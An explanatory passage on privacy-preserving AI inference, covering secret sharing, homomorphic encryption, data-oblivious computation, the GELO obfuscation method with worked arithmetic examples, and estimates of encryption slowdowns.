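For example, suppose two servers have to multiply the secret number 7 by a public weight of 3. The user splits 7 into two random-looking shares, 62 and 45, which add up to 107, or 7 if only the last two digits count. Each server gets one share, which tells it nothing about the 7. It multiplies its share by 3 and keeps the last two digits, so the two results are 86 and 35. The user adds these to get 121 and keeps the last two digits, 21.

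Multiplying two secret numbers is harder and usually requires the servers to exchange messages. Functions such as softmax are particularly slow to compute. Privacy depends on the servers not pooling their shares, so independent organizations need to run them.

Both methods are data-oblivious by construction. A server that cannot read a value cannot branch on it or use it as a memory address, so it has to perform a fixed sequence of operations. Instructions whose speed depends on their operands reveal nothing new, because the server can already see the operands, which look random. The user's device, which holds the key, still needs constant-time code.

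These methods also remove the need to trust the chip. Anderson and colleagues explain that whoever designs the hardware that processes readable data could always add a hidden way to extract it. But they consider both methods infeasible for modern AI inference, because inference takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks the methods can handle today.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) estimates the slowdown at 100 to 10,000 times, and *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) puts it at more than 100 times. Both are general estimates, not measurements of a particular model. A 300-token answer that normally takes 6 seconds would take 10 minutes if slowed 100 times and almost 17 hours if slowed 10,000 times. CipherGenome was only about five times slower with encryption, but it processes DNA sequences and keeps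 parts of the model on the owner's computer.

Belikov and Fedotov propose a faster compromise that disguises data instead of encrypting it. A protected graphics processor mixes the vectors of all tokens in a batch, using a new secret matrix A each time, and sends the mixture to an ordinary graphics processor for some of the large multiplications. If H contains the tokens' vectors and W the weights, the ordinary processor computes (AH)W, and the protected one multiplies the result by the inverse of A to undo the mixing and get HW.

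Suppose two tokens have the values 3 and 5, and the weight is 2. The protected processor sends 3 + 5 = 8 and 3 + 2·5 = 13, and receives 16 and 26. It recovers 2·5 as 26 − 16 = 10, and then 2·3 as 16 − 10 = 6.

In a test with Llama 2 7B, the method added about 20 to 30% to the computation, although sending data between machines took much longer in the prototype. It resisted the attacks the researchers tried, but its guarantee is weaker than encryption's. It also exposes the number of vectors in each batch to the ordinary processor, and the researchers exclude timing and cache leaks.

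Computing on encrypted data still requires the extra work of obliviousness. To look up a token's embedding under homomorphic encryption, the server has to process every row of the table, as in a full scan. To hide expert routing completely, it has to run every expert or, like CryptoMoE, drop some tokens.

The server also cannot tell when an answer ends, because it cannot read the end token. The user's device can decrypt each token and tell the server when to stop, but this reveals the answer's length. Otherwise, the server has to continue to a fixed limit, and encryption makes every dummy step slower. Padding a 300-token answer to 4,096 tokens takes 76 seconds at 20 milliseconds per step, but more than two hours if each step is 100 times slower.
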